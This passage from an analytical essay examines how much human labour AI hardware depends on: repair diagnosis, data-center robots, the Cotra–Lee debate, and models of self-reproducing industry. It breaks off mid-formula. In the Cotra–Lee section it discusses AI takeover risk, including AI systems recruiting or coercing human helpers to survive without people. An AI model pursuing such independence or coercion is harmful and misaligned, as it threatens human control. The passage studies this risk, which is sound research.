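If several rounds fail, expert technicians diagnose the machine themselves.

Google randomly assigned machines to either HardwareDx or its older system of hundreds of handwritten rules. With HardwareDx, repairs took 18.3% less time on machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs and 16.1% less on machines with Google's own AI chips. The H100 figure is less certain, with a standard error of 7.6 percentage points. The share of cases diagnosed automatically rose from 83% to 94% on the Nvidia machines and from 73% to 83% on Google's.

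Wen and colleagues write that such models could lead to "self-healing" data centers, but HardwareDx doesn't replace parts. Faster diagnosis saves rounds of work, but each remaining round still needs a technician, and the wait for a technician is even longer than the hours of testing.

### Trials of repair robots

Several companies want robots to do this manual work. Microsoft aims for "self-maintaining datacenters" in which robots handle hardware from rack assembly to removal. Meta has made the most publicly known progress, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED.

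| Robot | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed Watney robots at Meta | Swapping network cables | On trial since June 2025; slower than people and supervised |
| Kinova arm at Meta | Switching servers off and on | On trial |
| ABB robots at Meta | Unplugging and reinserting parts | On trial |
| Meta's mobile robots | Moving racks, tracking inventory | Working at several sites |
| Microsoft's transceiver robot | Handling the plug-in modules that connect optical cables | Early system |
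| Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot | Looking for heat and leaks | In use; alerts human staff |

One worker told WIRED that a good cable-swapping robot could do up to 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Some of its inventory robots have grayscale cameras and can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution."

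Microsoft explains that cables are difficult for robots to handle because they are thin and flexible and block one another from the view of a robot's cameras. SoftBank (2025) describes a server rack that replaces cables with built-in power and network connections, so a robot only has to push a server into place. This makes the robot's job much easier, but it works only in data centers that have bought such racks.

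Other projects are at an earlier stage or have a narrower purpose. Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* reports that Google is particularly interested in robots for GPU racks, which are much heavier than ordinary racks. According to Jacobs in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, the robot dog Spot costs $175,000 to $300,000 and can warn technicians that a power unit is overheating, but it doesn't repair the unit.

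A data center in orbit would have no technicians nearby, so *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study, assigns routine repairs to robots. It calls for replaceable cartridges and radiator panels, at least four separate cooling loops per computing unit, and robots that can rescue other robots. People would still supervise or remotely operate some of the machines. At the gigawatt scale, the design also needs warehouses, repair facilities, cargo vehicles and technical staff. A data center designed for robots from the start could do without many on-site technicians, but it would still depend on an industry elsewhere.

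### Power, chip factories and mines

Most of the human work behind AI happens outside data centers, which each employ few people. ACS's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an estimate of 15 to 300 workers at a typical site. Meta's giant Hyperion project in Louisiana is expected to need 7,500 construction workers and 1,000 permanent staff.

In a January 2026 essay, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described the work that AI systems would have to take over to survive without people. They would need to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power plants.

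Electricity is the most urgent need in this chain, since chips stop as soon as the power does. Software already controls much of the demand at an AI data center, but sudden changes in that demand can strain the supply. During Llama 3's training, thousands of GPUs sometimes paused or restarted together, changing the site's power use by tens of megawatts within moments. Someone has to build and maintain a grid that can absorb such swings. Cotra notes that people might keep building and maintaining power plants even after AI could direct robots to do it. But she expects the AI industry to race to automate its own production once that is possible, and doubts that obstacles such as regulation would delay this by more than a couple of years.

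The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, guessed that chip factories are probably much more automated in their routine work. He thought they still need people because machines break down, often at night, and fixing them takes very specific knowledge. Lee was debating Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published by the magazine Asterisk in 2026, and added that he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong opinion.

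Mining and the upkeep of communication networks involve work in scattered, awkward places. Lee mentioned people who climb poles to replace fiber-optic cables, crawl through narrow spaces to connect them, or do what the machines at a mine in Chile can't.

The evidence for these outer parts of the chain is much weaker than the failure logs. Cotra suggested a research project on how much of the work in power production and at the chipmaker TSMC is automated, and which tasks people still do. Without such a survey, nobody can reliably estimate the industry's parts closure, the share of its necessary parts and materials that it could make without human labor.

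### Robot hands and touch

Cotra and Lee differ by decades on when AI could do without people, largely because they disagree about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by the AI that controls them, while Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also far from good enough.

Lee's first example is the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance fairly easily, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it because that takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In her summary, Brooks argues that engineers lack even the sensors to record what people feel when they use their hands, so robots have no suitable data to learn from. Brooks also warns that humanoid robots can injure people if they fall.

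Collier also mentioned the possible reply that robots don't need to feel as people do. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Cotra asked whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls with experience. Otherwise, it would be a gap in knowledge, and it's harder to predict when that would close.

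Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for instance with bigger knobs. SoftBank's cable-free rack is an example of such a redesign. Meta's trouble with GB300 cabling shows why this may be necessary, but not whether the robots' hands or their control software are the main problem.

### Durability and the cost of repairs

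A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee pointed out that a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot may cost more to maintain than its work is worth, however good its software is.

Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate from production figures if manufacturers made good robots and doubled their output every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably once mass production starts, but he didn't think repair costs do. His example was Starship, whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he reported on them six years earlier. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs.

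For robots that repair one another, the limit is easy to state. Suppose a robot works for T hours between breakdowns, and fixing it takes h hours of robot labor, including the labor to make the spare parts. Repairs then use up a share

h/T

of all the robots' working time. If a robot breaks down after 100 working hours and needs 20 hours of repair, the robots have 80% of their time left for other work. If it needs 120 hours, they can't even keep themselves going. The truss robots in the laboratory could replace a dead part within minutes, but that didn't include any of the labor of making the part.

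Reliable figures for humanoid robots at work are scarce. Cotra roughly estimated that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands a year, and she agreed that the robots aren't very useful yet. humanoid.guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* reports that a company in Michigan intends to deploy 143 in a data center, with the first 30 in production. Robots that have left the factory aren't necessarily doing jobs that people used to do.

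### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects companies to keep combining specialized robots with people, because this is usually cheaper than using a humanoid robot. A robot fixed to a factory floor can do 99% of a job if someone sets a box of parts beside it. Replacing that person may take much longer than automating the rest of the job. Lee said that ten years ago the self-driving company Waymo could handle about 99% of situations, but it was very hard to predict when the company would reach 99.99%.

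Cotra answers that AI may learn the remaining physical tasks together instead of one at a time. Programmers had to automate arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and program at around the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects training on many physical tasks to produce robots that can also handle new ones. This is plausible, but language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, and if Brooks is right about touch, robots have nothing comparable to learn from.

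Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how many people the last tasks would require. Cotra found it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large population of AI systems with help from only thousands of people. Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the tasks are spread around the world and someone has to be at each mine or factory when a problem arises.

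Suppose, for illustration, that 30 million people now do the necessary work and machines take over 99% of it. The remaining 1% would occupy 300,000 people if each could work on it full-time. But if every site needs a person nearby for a job that comes up once a week, the total could be many times higher. Remotely operated robots would weaken Lee's argument, since one operator could help at several distant sites in a day.

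### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's last objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers have but textbooks lack. He imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and manuals behind. The rest of humanity might then need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

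Cotra replied that companies could train AI systems on this know-how before any such crisis, since automating the specialists' work would be profitable. Cotra added that more capable AI systems could also work out missing details by reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes. Lee questioned the first reply, asking whether replacing the workers would make a chip factory produce much more. Cotra and Collier answered that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, and that a shortage of trained people makes it harder to build factories elsewhere.

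Google's repair system gives some support to Cotra's first reply. HardwareDx learned partly from records of technicians' repairs and partly from cases where experts had identified the faulty parts, so a model can learn some of what experienced workers know. But collecting the experts' labels takes many months for each new type of machine, and the repair records can be misleading. If a technician reseats three parts at once and the machine recovers, the record doesn't show which part was at fault. A chip factory would have the same problem with far more machines and steps.

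### How many people does AI depend on?

Cotra thinks it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, but she calls this a guess, and neither she nor Lee offered a calculation. Her guess fits the impression that most of the work happens outside data centers. Even a thousand large sites with 300 workers each would employ 300,000 people, or 3% of ten million.

Anyone actually counting the workers who keep AI hardware running would have to decide whom to include. Collier pointed out that the industries that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A copper mine, for example, supplies houses and cars as well as data centers, so one could count all its miners, a share of them, or only as many as would be needed if AI were the mine's only customer.

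Cotra wants someone to make this count and track it over time, because the number matters for the risk of AI taking power from people. If AI systems needed only a few thousand human helpers, they might be able to recruit or coerce enough people.

The number of people needed also depends on how long AI has to keep running. For a week, a data center might need only its own technicians and the people who run the power supply. For ten years, it would also need the people who make and deliver new chips and spare parts, and those who supply their factories.

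## Economic models of industry that reproduces itself without people

No single machine or building behind today's AI could reproduce itself, since a data center can't make chips and a chip factory can't mine copper, but the industry as a whole might be able to. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could build more robots, argues that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself, but a large set of factories that make one another's machines could. Such an industry would have organizational closure even though no individual machine in it would.

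Industry already reproduces itself with people's help. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes an industrialized nation as a growing, self-replicating "organism" of humans and machines. Several researchers have tried to calculate how fast industry would grow if machines also did the humans' work.

### Production and wear

Suppose each unit of equipment makes p units of its own kind a year, and a fraction d of all equipment wears out each year. An industry that starts with K₀ units then has, after t years,

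K = K₀ × e^((p − d)t).

Suppose a stock of equipment produces new equipment at rate p and wears out at rate d, both measured as fractions of the stock per year. The stock persists if p is at least d, and it grows at the rate p − d. With p = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.8 a year, and the stock doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.87 years. If p = 0 and d is still 0.1, half the equipment is gone after ln 2 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 7 years.

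An AI data center by itself has p = 0, however valuable its output.

### One missing part

A "unit of equipment" in this formula is a bundle of lathes, trucks, furnaces and power lines, and p is above zero only if the industry can make everything in the bundle.

Suppose an industry needs 1,000 kinds of parts and can make 990 of them, so its parts closure is 99%. One of the ten it can't make is a control chip that every machine needs. If outside deliveries stop, the number of working machines can't exceed the number of working chips, however many motors and frames the factories make. If 10% of the chips fail each year, half the machines will be idle in about seven years, just as if the industry made no equipment. A stockpile would postpone the decline, and redesigning the machines to work without the chip would end it, provided none of the other nine missing parts caused the same problem.

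Closure of 99% is still very useful as long as deliveries continue. A 100-ton factory on the Moon that could make 99% of its own mass would need one ton from Earth for each copy instead of 100. But the deliveries have to grow as fast as the number of factories. Going from 512 factories to 1,024 would take 512 tons.

Making a missing part can also require new tools, which have parts of their own. *Are self replicating machines feasible* therefore counts the tools as well as the parts, and treats nearly complete closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical issue for a self-replicating factory.

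### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, engineers took up closure as a practical problem in a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara (proceedings edited by Freitas and Gilbreath). Von Neumann had surrounded his machine with ready-made parts, but the NASA team wanted a factory that would start from lunar soil and sunlight. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" that could produce its own mass in a year.

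In Freitas and Zachary's (1981) design for the seed, paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into a basalt floor, and mining robots would dig up more soil and carry it in. One part of the factory extracts chemical elements from the soil, another turns them into parts, tools and electronics, and a third assembles these into machines. The factory spreads outward in a circle, which keeps the distances inside it short.

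The Santa Clara team counted assembly techniques toward closure as well as parts and materials. Its strategy was to look for gaps, change the design to fill them and look again. A rigorous proof of closure would be extremely laborious, because someone would have to list every screw, spring and circuit in the seed, then show that the factory could make each one in the right quantity within a year. *Self-replicating systems* (Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), a separate NASA memorandum from that July, also discusses the closure problem.

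Freitas and Gilbreath mention another proposed factory that could produce its own mass in metal products in less than six days, some 60 times faster than the seed. But this factory was only partly self-replicating, so how fast a machine can produce its own weight in goods is a poor guide to how fast it can reproduce.

They also imagined a business selling "mule" factories, which could make goods but not more factories because they would lack one vital process or piece of software. They expected a black market in kits that restored the missing element. The team did not expect people to disappear from industry on Earth any time soon, and thought a few might be worth having on site even on the Moon to deal with unforeseen faults.

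Nobody has built the factory. Later designers have made closure a constraint from the start. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024), for example, begins with a list of materials available on the Moon and works up to 3D-printed components.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought considers an industry on Earth that already has capable AI, and divides its growth into three stages:

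- **AI-directed human labor.** AI systems watch people work through cameras and microphones, give them advice and reorganize their factories. Forethought guesses that this doubles the output of each worker, that better-run firms triple it, and that office workers who move to manual jobs double it again. It rounds the total to a tenfold increase.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace the workers and build more machines. At first their number doubles about once a year.
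- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures. The doubling time could fall to days or weeks.

The first stage makes industry more productive but not more self-sufficient, because it still needs as many people as before. Self-reproduction begins in the second stage, and Forethought estimates its speed in two ways.

One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about 48% of its physical capital, which suggests that the capital could double in about two years. This estimate leaves out wear and the output of newly built equipment, but the two omissions roughly cancel. The growth formula, which includes both, gives 1.8 years when annual output is 48% of capital (p = 0.48) and annual wear is 10% (d = 0.1). Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to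 four.

The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price assumes that the factory will make robots for many years. Doubling the number of robots within a year would require building new factories immediately, and fast construction is expensive. After adding these costs and subtracting the cost of the human mental work that AI would replace, Forethought estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about a year or less.

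Forethought acknowledges that both methods are rough. Its note gives a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, with people doing much of the work.

Forethought also expects growth to speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. From the record of other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings and the first ones take a year each. The next three would take half a year each, the three after that a quarter, and so on, for a total of

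3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years,

by which time the number of robots would be infinite. The trend must obviously break before then, and the calculation doesn't show where. Forethought's own extrapolation to the largest robot population that sunlight could support gives doubling times ranging from a few days to less than a second, depending on the learning rate. The last figure is absurd, so Forethought relies on comparisons with animals to set the upper limit.

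### An estimate from US production data

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The data come from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project the country's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result, but the US economy changed far less in those years than Binder's automated economy would.

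Suppose a single industry makes $2 worth of goods a year with each dollar's worth of equipment, and uses up $1.10 of those goods as materials and energy. That leaves 90 cents for new equipment, so p = 0.9. If 10 cents' worth of equipment wears out each year, the industry grows by 80% a year.

With about 400 industries, the same condition becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the materials each one uses up, D the equipment it has to replace and B the equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. Binder looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate g. Von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum rate, so the theories of self-reproducing machines and self-reproducing economies both go back to him.

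In Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the fastest-growing mix of industries has far more machinery (17.1% of output, up from 1.1% today) and construction (19.5%, up from 4.7%). Robots and data centers replace the workers. A $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, and one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building, replaces more than a hundred workers.

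The series adds complications one at a time. Each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it, and the entries are doubling times in years:

| Assumption added | Plants used as they are now | Around the clock, with realistic downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
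| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. Data from other rich countries give similar results. The estimate assumes no new technology beyond what replaces the workers, so further advances could speed up growth. Even without new inventions, a third installment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds doubling times of four to eight months if producers use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and choose the best methods from any period since 1947.

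In the series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years with plants running around the clock, although Binder's essay says it would make no significant difference. A tenfold increase is not an extreme case, because the estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of about 10,000. Replying to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth a lot, but he doubted it would stay that high for long.

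### The first doubling

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few robots and too few of the machines that make them. A second installment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition as the growth of a new automated sector that receives investment from the old economy and reinvests everything it makes.

Suppose the old economy produces Y a year and invests a share s of it in the new sector, which grows at the rate g. If a dollar of yearly output requires c dollars of equipment, the new sector produces as much as the old one after

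(1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s) years.

With g = 0.6 and c = 2, this takes 5.4 years if the old economy invests 5% of its output and 3.2 years if it invests 20%. Quadrupling the investment saves only about two years, because most of the growth comes from the new sector itself. In Binder's more detailed simulation, total production also takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two.

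A reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder's main answer is that countries and companies that reinvested most of their output would soon overtake competitors that consumed theirs. An economy that reinvested half would still double every 20 months. People could also decide to build much less, so the figures are estimates of how fast production could grow rather than forecasts.

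### Delays and scarce materials

A half-finished factory makes nothing, and waiting costs more when everything else is growing quickly. If new equipment starts work τ years after other equipment has made it, the growth rate in the one-industry example becomes the solution of

g = p × e^(−gτ) − d.

With p = 0.9, d = 0.1 and a delay of one year, the growth rate g falls from 0.8 to about 0.47, and the doubling time rises from 0.87 to 1.5 years. In Binder's full model, an average delay of two years for buildings alone has a similar effect. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use the materials gradually. So delays could easily add months to the doubling time, but they are unlikely to raise it from one year to ten.

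Metal ores probably matter less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average copper content of ore has fallen from 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%. An economy ten times the present size would mine ore with roughly 0.15% copper, using more than three times as much equipment per ton of metal. Below about 0.1%, the copper sits inside ordinary rock crystals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses.

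Oil is a tighter limit, because building enough equipment for a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the reserves. If all mining and drilling, including for oil and gas, needed five times as much equipment, the economy would double in 1.4 years instead of 0.88. If it needed 20 times as much, doubling would take more than four years.

Some readers suspected that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder answered that chip production accounts for a small share of the equipment and that extra capacity could make up for long waits, but he conceded that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. This matters because the tables measure inputs in dollars, and a part that costs almost nothing can still stop production. The model in effect assumes full parts closure, with every industry able to expand in proportion, so it can't test whether anyone could build ten times as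 many of the most specialized machines.

### Energy payback

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar panels take energy to make, which limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. If a power system takes T years to produce as much energy as went into building it, an economy that relies on it can't grow faster than 1/T per year. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, so the number of such panels could double every 10 × ln 2 ≈ 7 days at best.

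Growth would be far slower with real solar power. A fourth installment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy running on today's utility-scale panels, the power sector would need 1.6 years of its own output to replace itself. The whole economy could then double no faster than about every 1.4 years. Another estimate in the series gives about the same speed for panels with four hours of battery storage, but Binder later agreed with a reader that four hours would not be enough.

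Binder proposes a solar power system designed to reproduce quickly rather than last 25 years. The panels would be thin plastic films stapled to the ground, with iron-air batteries for the night, and would last only a year. In about ten days, the system would generate as much energy as was used to build it, including storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines. Counting the factories that make it and the delays in building them, it could double about every 16 days at best.

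The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. After a few doublings of world power use, it would also need more iodine and cesium than the world's known reserves, unless engineers found other sources or materials. The design covers only energy. Binder thinks the long supply chains for robots and chips could be a tighter limit, but a harder one to calculate.

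### Industry and the fastest-reproducing organisms

Forethought supports its figure of days or weeks for the third stage by pointing out that animals with brains already reproduce that fast. Here are its examples and Binder's next to the industrial estimates:

| System | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae | A couple of hours | Observed in good conditions |
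| Fruit flies | Days | Observed in good conditions |
| Rats | About six weeks | Observed in good conditions |
| Fast-reproducing solar power system (Binder) | At least 16 days | Calculated, energy system only |
| Robot factories with present technology (Forethought) | About a year | Calculated |
| Automated economy with US methods (Binder) | 9 to 14 months | Calculated, with all output reinvested |
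| NASA's lunar seed | About a year | Design target |
| The world's robots, most recent doubling | Six years | Observed, with human labor |

Small size explains part of the difference. If a machine takes in materials through its surface, a version half as long has a quarter of the surface but only an eighth of the mass to build, so it can copy itself in half the time. A rat is about 100,000 times as long as a bacterium that divides every half hour, so by this rule it should take almost six years to double. Rats grow faster than that because their lungs, guts and blood vessels provide much more surface and carry supplies inward. Factories similarly have roads, pipes and cables.

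Flies and rats also have the advantage, which the comparison leaves out, of eating food that other organisms have made, so they start with ready-made sugars and amino acids. An industry that starts from rock and sunlight is more like cyanobacteria, which build themselves from light, carbon dioxide and minerals and reproduce even faster. But cyanobacteria can't supply electricity, build large solid structures or carry energy over long distances. Forethought acknowledges that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy, and offers rats as the more cautious example. But rats can't build things like chip factories either. These examples show that matter can reproduce quickly, but they don't show that machines that do so could also make everything else in an economy.

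Binder's energy calculation narrows the range somewhat. Tiny machines that store power overnight and send it across a continent would still need batteries and cables, so their energy system would take weeks to double. If they did all their work where the sunlight fell, energy requirements alone wouldn't rule out doubling in a few days.

### The assumption that AI can do all the work

All these estimates assume AI that can already do the necessary labor, and Binder says current systems are not close to this. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. Likewise, a forecast of yearly doubling is only as strong as the case for full automation. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion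 is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

Binder expects AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots too. People have done skilled physical work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so he thinks robots mainly lack good control, and that even simple grippers will be able to do a lot once AI provides it. This history is good evidence that AI could do the tasks operators already do remotely. It is weaker evidence for repairs in cramped or scattered places and for work that depends on touch, where today's machines still need people on site.

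Binder also considers the case where AI can't do everything. If people still have to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. The argument depends on displaced workers being able to learn the remaining jobs and live near them, which may be unrealistic if those jobs require years of experience with a particular chip-making machine.

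Even if Binder is right about growth, the industry would not be self-sufficient during those four years. At 20 times its present size, it would still stop if the people doing the last human tasks stopped working.

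## Whether general intelligence requires self-maintenance

The models of self-reproducing industry assume AI that can do almost any human job. Jaeger doubts that present methods can produce such AI. On Jaeger's account, a system that doesn't manufacture itself has no goals of its own, so nothing is good or bad for it. It therefore can't tell what matters in an unfamiliar situation, and it can only solve problems that somebody else has defined. General intelligence includes finding and defining problems, so in Jaeger's view such a system can't have it.

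If general intelligence requires self-maintenance, whatever stops AI from maintaining itself also stops it from becoming generally intelligent. Otherwise, AI could match people at nearly every kind of mental work while people kept repairing its hardware. The argument's step from self-manufacture to goals is open to doubt, and the later steps need separate support even if that one is accepted.

### Seven marks and two kinds of world

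Jaeger takes a list of the minimal characteristics of general intelligence from the cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat:

1. reasoning, especially drawing inferences
2. solving problems
3. learning
4. using common sense
5. setting and adjusting one's own goals
6. dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
7. creating new representations of what one knows

Jaeger holds that people can formalize (express in exact rules and symbols) only the first three, and that they can formalize learning only when it can be put into statements. AI research deals with those three and can't handle the other four.

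"General intelligence" more often means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could do that without the fifth mark, even if people chose every task for it. So Jaeger's conclusion follows partly from the choice of definition. The other three disputed marks are more useful for testing the argument, because a system without them would do ordinary work badly.

Jaeger explains the split between the marks using the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem is well defined, with a starting state, a target state and a finite set of steps to search. Chess is a small world because its rules determine the legal moves in every position, even though the number of possible games is astronomical. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems don't come with a list of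 possible moves. For example, a shopkeeper whose sales are falling doesn't know whether to consider prices, the weather or a new bus route.

Jaeger argues that organisms live in a large world and algorithms operate in a small one, and that a regress prevents any algorithm from getting from the small world to the large one. To search for a solution, a program needs a list of the relevant features of the situation. Making that list is itself a search, which needs its own list, and so on.

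But organisms don't solve this regress either. A bacterium inherits receptors that respond to sugar and to toxins. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that innate behavior stores the results of countless past trials and errors. Training also stores the results of trial and error, in a model's weights. The regress shows that any system needs some initial knowledge of what matters, but it doesn't show that only evolution can provide it.

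Going by his interview with Sheffield, *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Jaeger would likely reply that people put the meaning into a language model when they select and format its training data, set its training targets and write the prompt. This is true of current models, but it leaves open whether a borrowed sense of what matters can work as well as one's own. A lawyer can find the relevant facts in a client's case without sharing the client's goals, but the lawyer is alive, so this example doesn't show that a nonliving system could do the same.

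### Uses that nobody can list

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives a more detailed reason why algorithms can't cope with a large world. It concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for what the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A step offers a way to climb, and a locked door prevents entry. Affordances depend on the agent's goals and abilities as well as on the object.

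An object can have many uses that its maker never intended. A screwdriver can open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corner can crack a coconut. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can write down a complete list of uses in advance, though they don't claim that the number is infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block can hold down paper isn't enough to infer that it can crack a coconut.

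Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed set of categories and rules. It is like someone building with Lego, who can make an enormous number of things, but only by joining bricks in the ways they were designed to fit. If the builder also has tape and a knife, nobody can list all the possibilities. The researchers conclude that algorithms can't discover new affordances and that some behavior of organisms is beyond any computer.

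Nobody can list all the uses of an object, but the argument is too quick to conclude from this that no algorithm can find them. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, yet a program can produce new ones. A program could likewise propose a use for an engine block, try it and keep it if it worked.

Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might detect that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to tell that these properties were useful. If opening the nut takes several steps, the early ones give no sign of progress. This is a good objection to blind search. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, a robot choosing at random would need a million attempts on average. If past learning narrowed the choice to two plausible actions per step, it would need only 64.

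They also admit that a program could work out that an engine block can be used to crack coconuts if it knew three things: the block has hard, sharp corners, hitting breakable things on such corners breaks them, and coconuts are breakable. In their view, this use would not be new because it already followed from what the program knew. But a person who uses the block this way knows the same three things, so by this standard the person hasn't discovered anything new either.

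Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs fully determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from the history of its own internal organization. A forum reply, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that this history sounds like another name for memory, which language models have in their weights and in the text they are working from. This answers the literal claim, but Roli and colleagues mean only an organization that the system itself keeps rebuilding, and a file of weights does not rebuild itself.

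### The dented robot

Two of the three authors, Roli and Kauffman, had already used a more physical example in *Emergence of Organisms* (2020). They imagine robots sweeping a floor where bumps happen to lie near the sockets the robots use to recharge. The robots can't detect bumps, because their designers gave them only the equipment the job seemed to need, such as a battery gauge, proximity sensors, a camera, wheels and a vacuum cleaner.

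One robot then hits something hard, which dents its aluminum body. The dent happens to fit the bumps, and the robot now gets to the sockets faster. The dent has become a bump detector, so the bumps now have a meaning for this robot that nobody programmed. Later another robot damages a wheel and acquires a bulge that fits the first robot's dent, so it can find the sockets by following the first robot.

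Roli and Kauffman use the example to criticize simulations. A simulated robot can only exploit properties that the programmer included, and few programmers would include the exact shape of a dent. However, the example is poor support for the idea that intelligence needs self-maintenance, because the robot makes none of its own parts and can't repair the dent. It needs a body that the world can change and a controller that can learn from the change. An ordinary learning algorithm might serve as the controller, provided that a sensor registered the jolt when the dent met the bump.

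Roli and Kauffman argued that robots would have to develop new sensors and new ways of acting, not just acquire dents that happened to be useful, to keep finding affordances as organisms do. But they thought advances in AI and robotics made such machines look possible.

### Measuring intelligence by performance

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without reference to how the agent is kept running. They based this on definitions by psychologists, most of which they found involved succeeding at goals in unfamiliar conditions.

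They then made this exact. The agent π takes actions in an environment μ, which sends back observations and rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1, and V(π, μ) is the total the agent can expect. Its intelligence is

the sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

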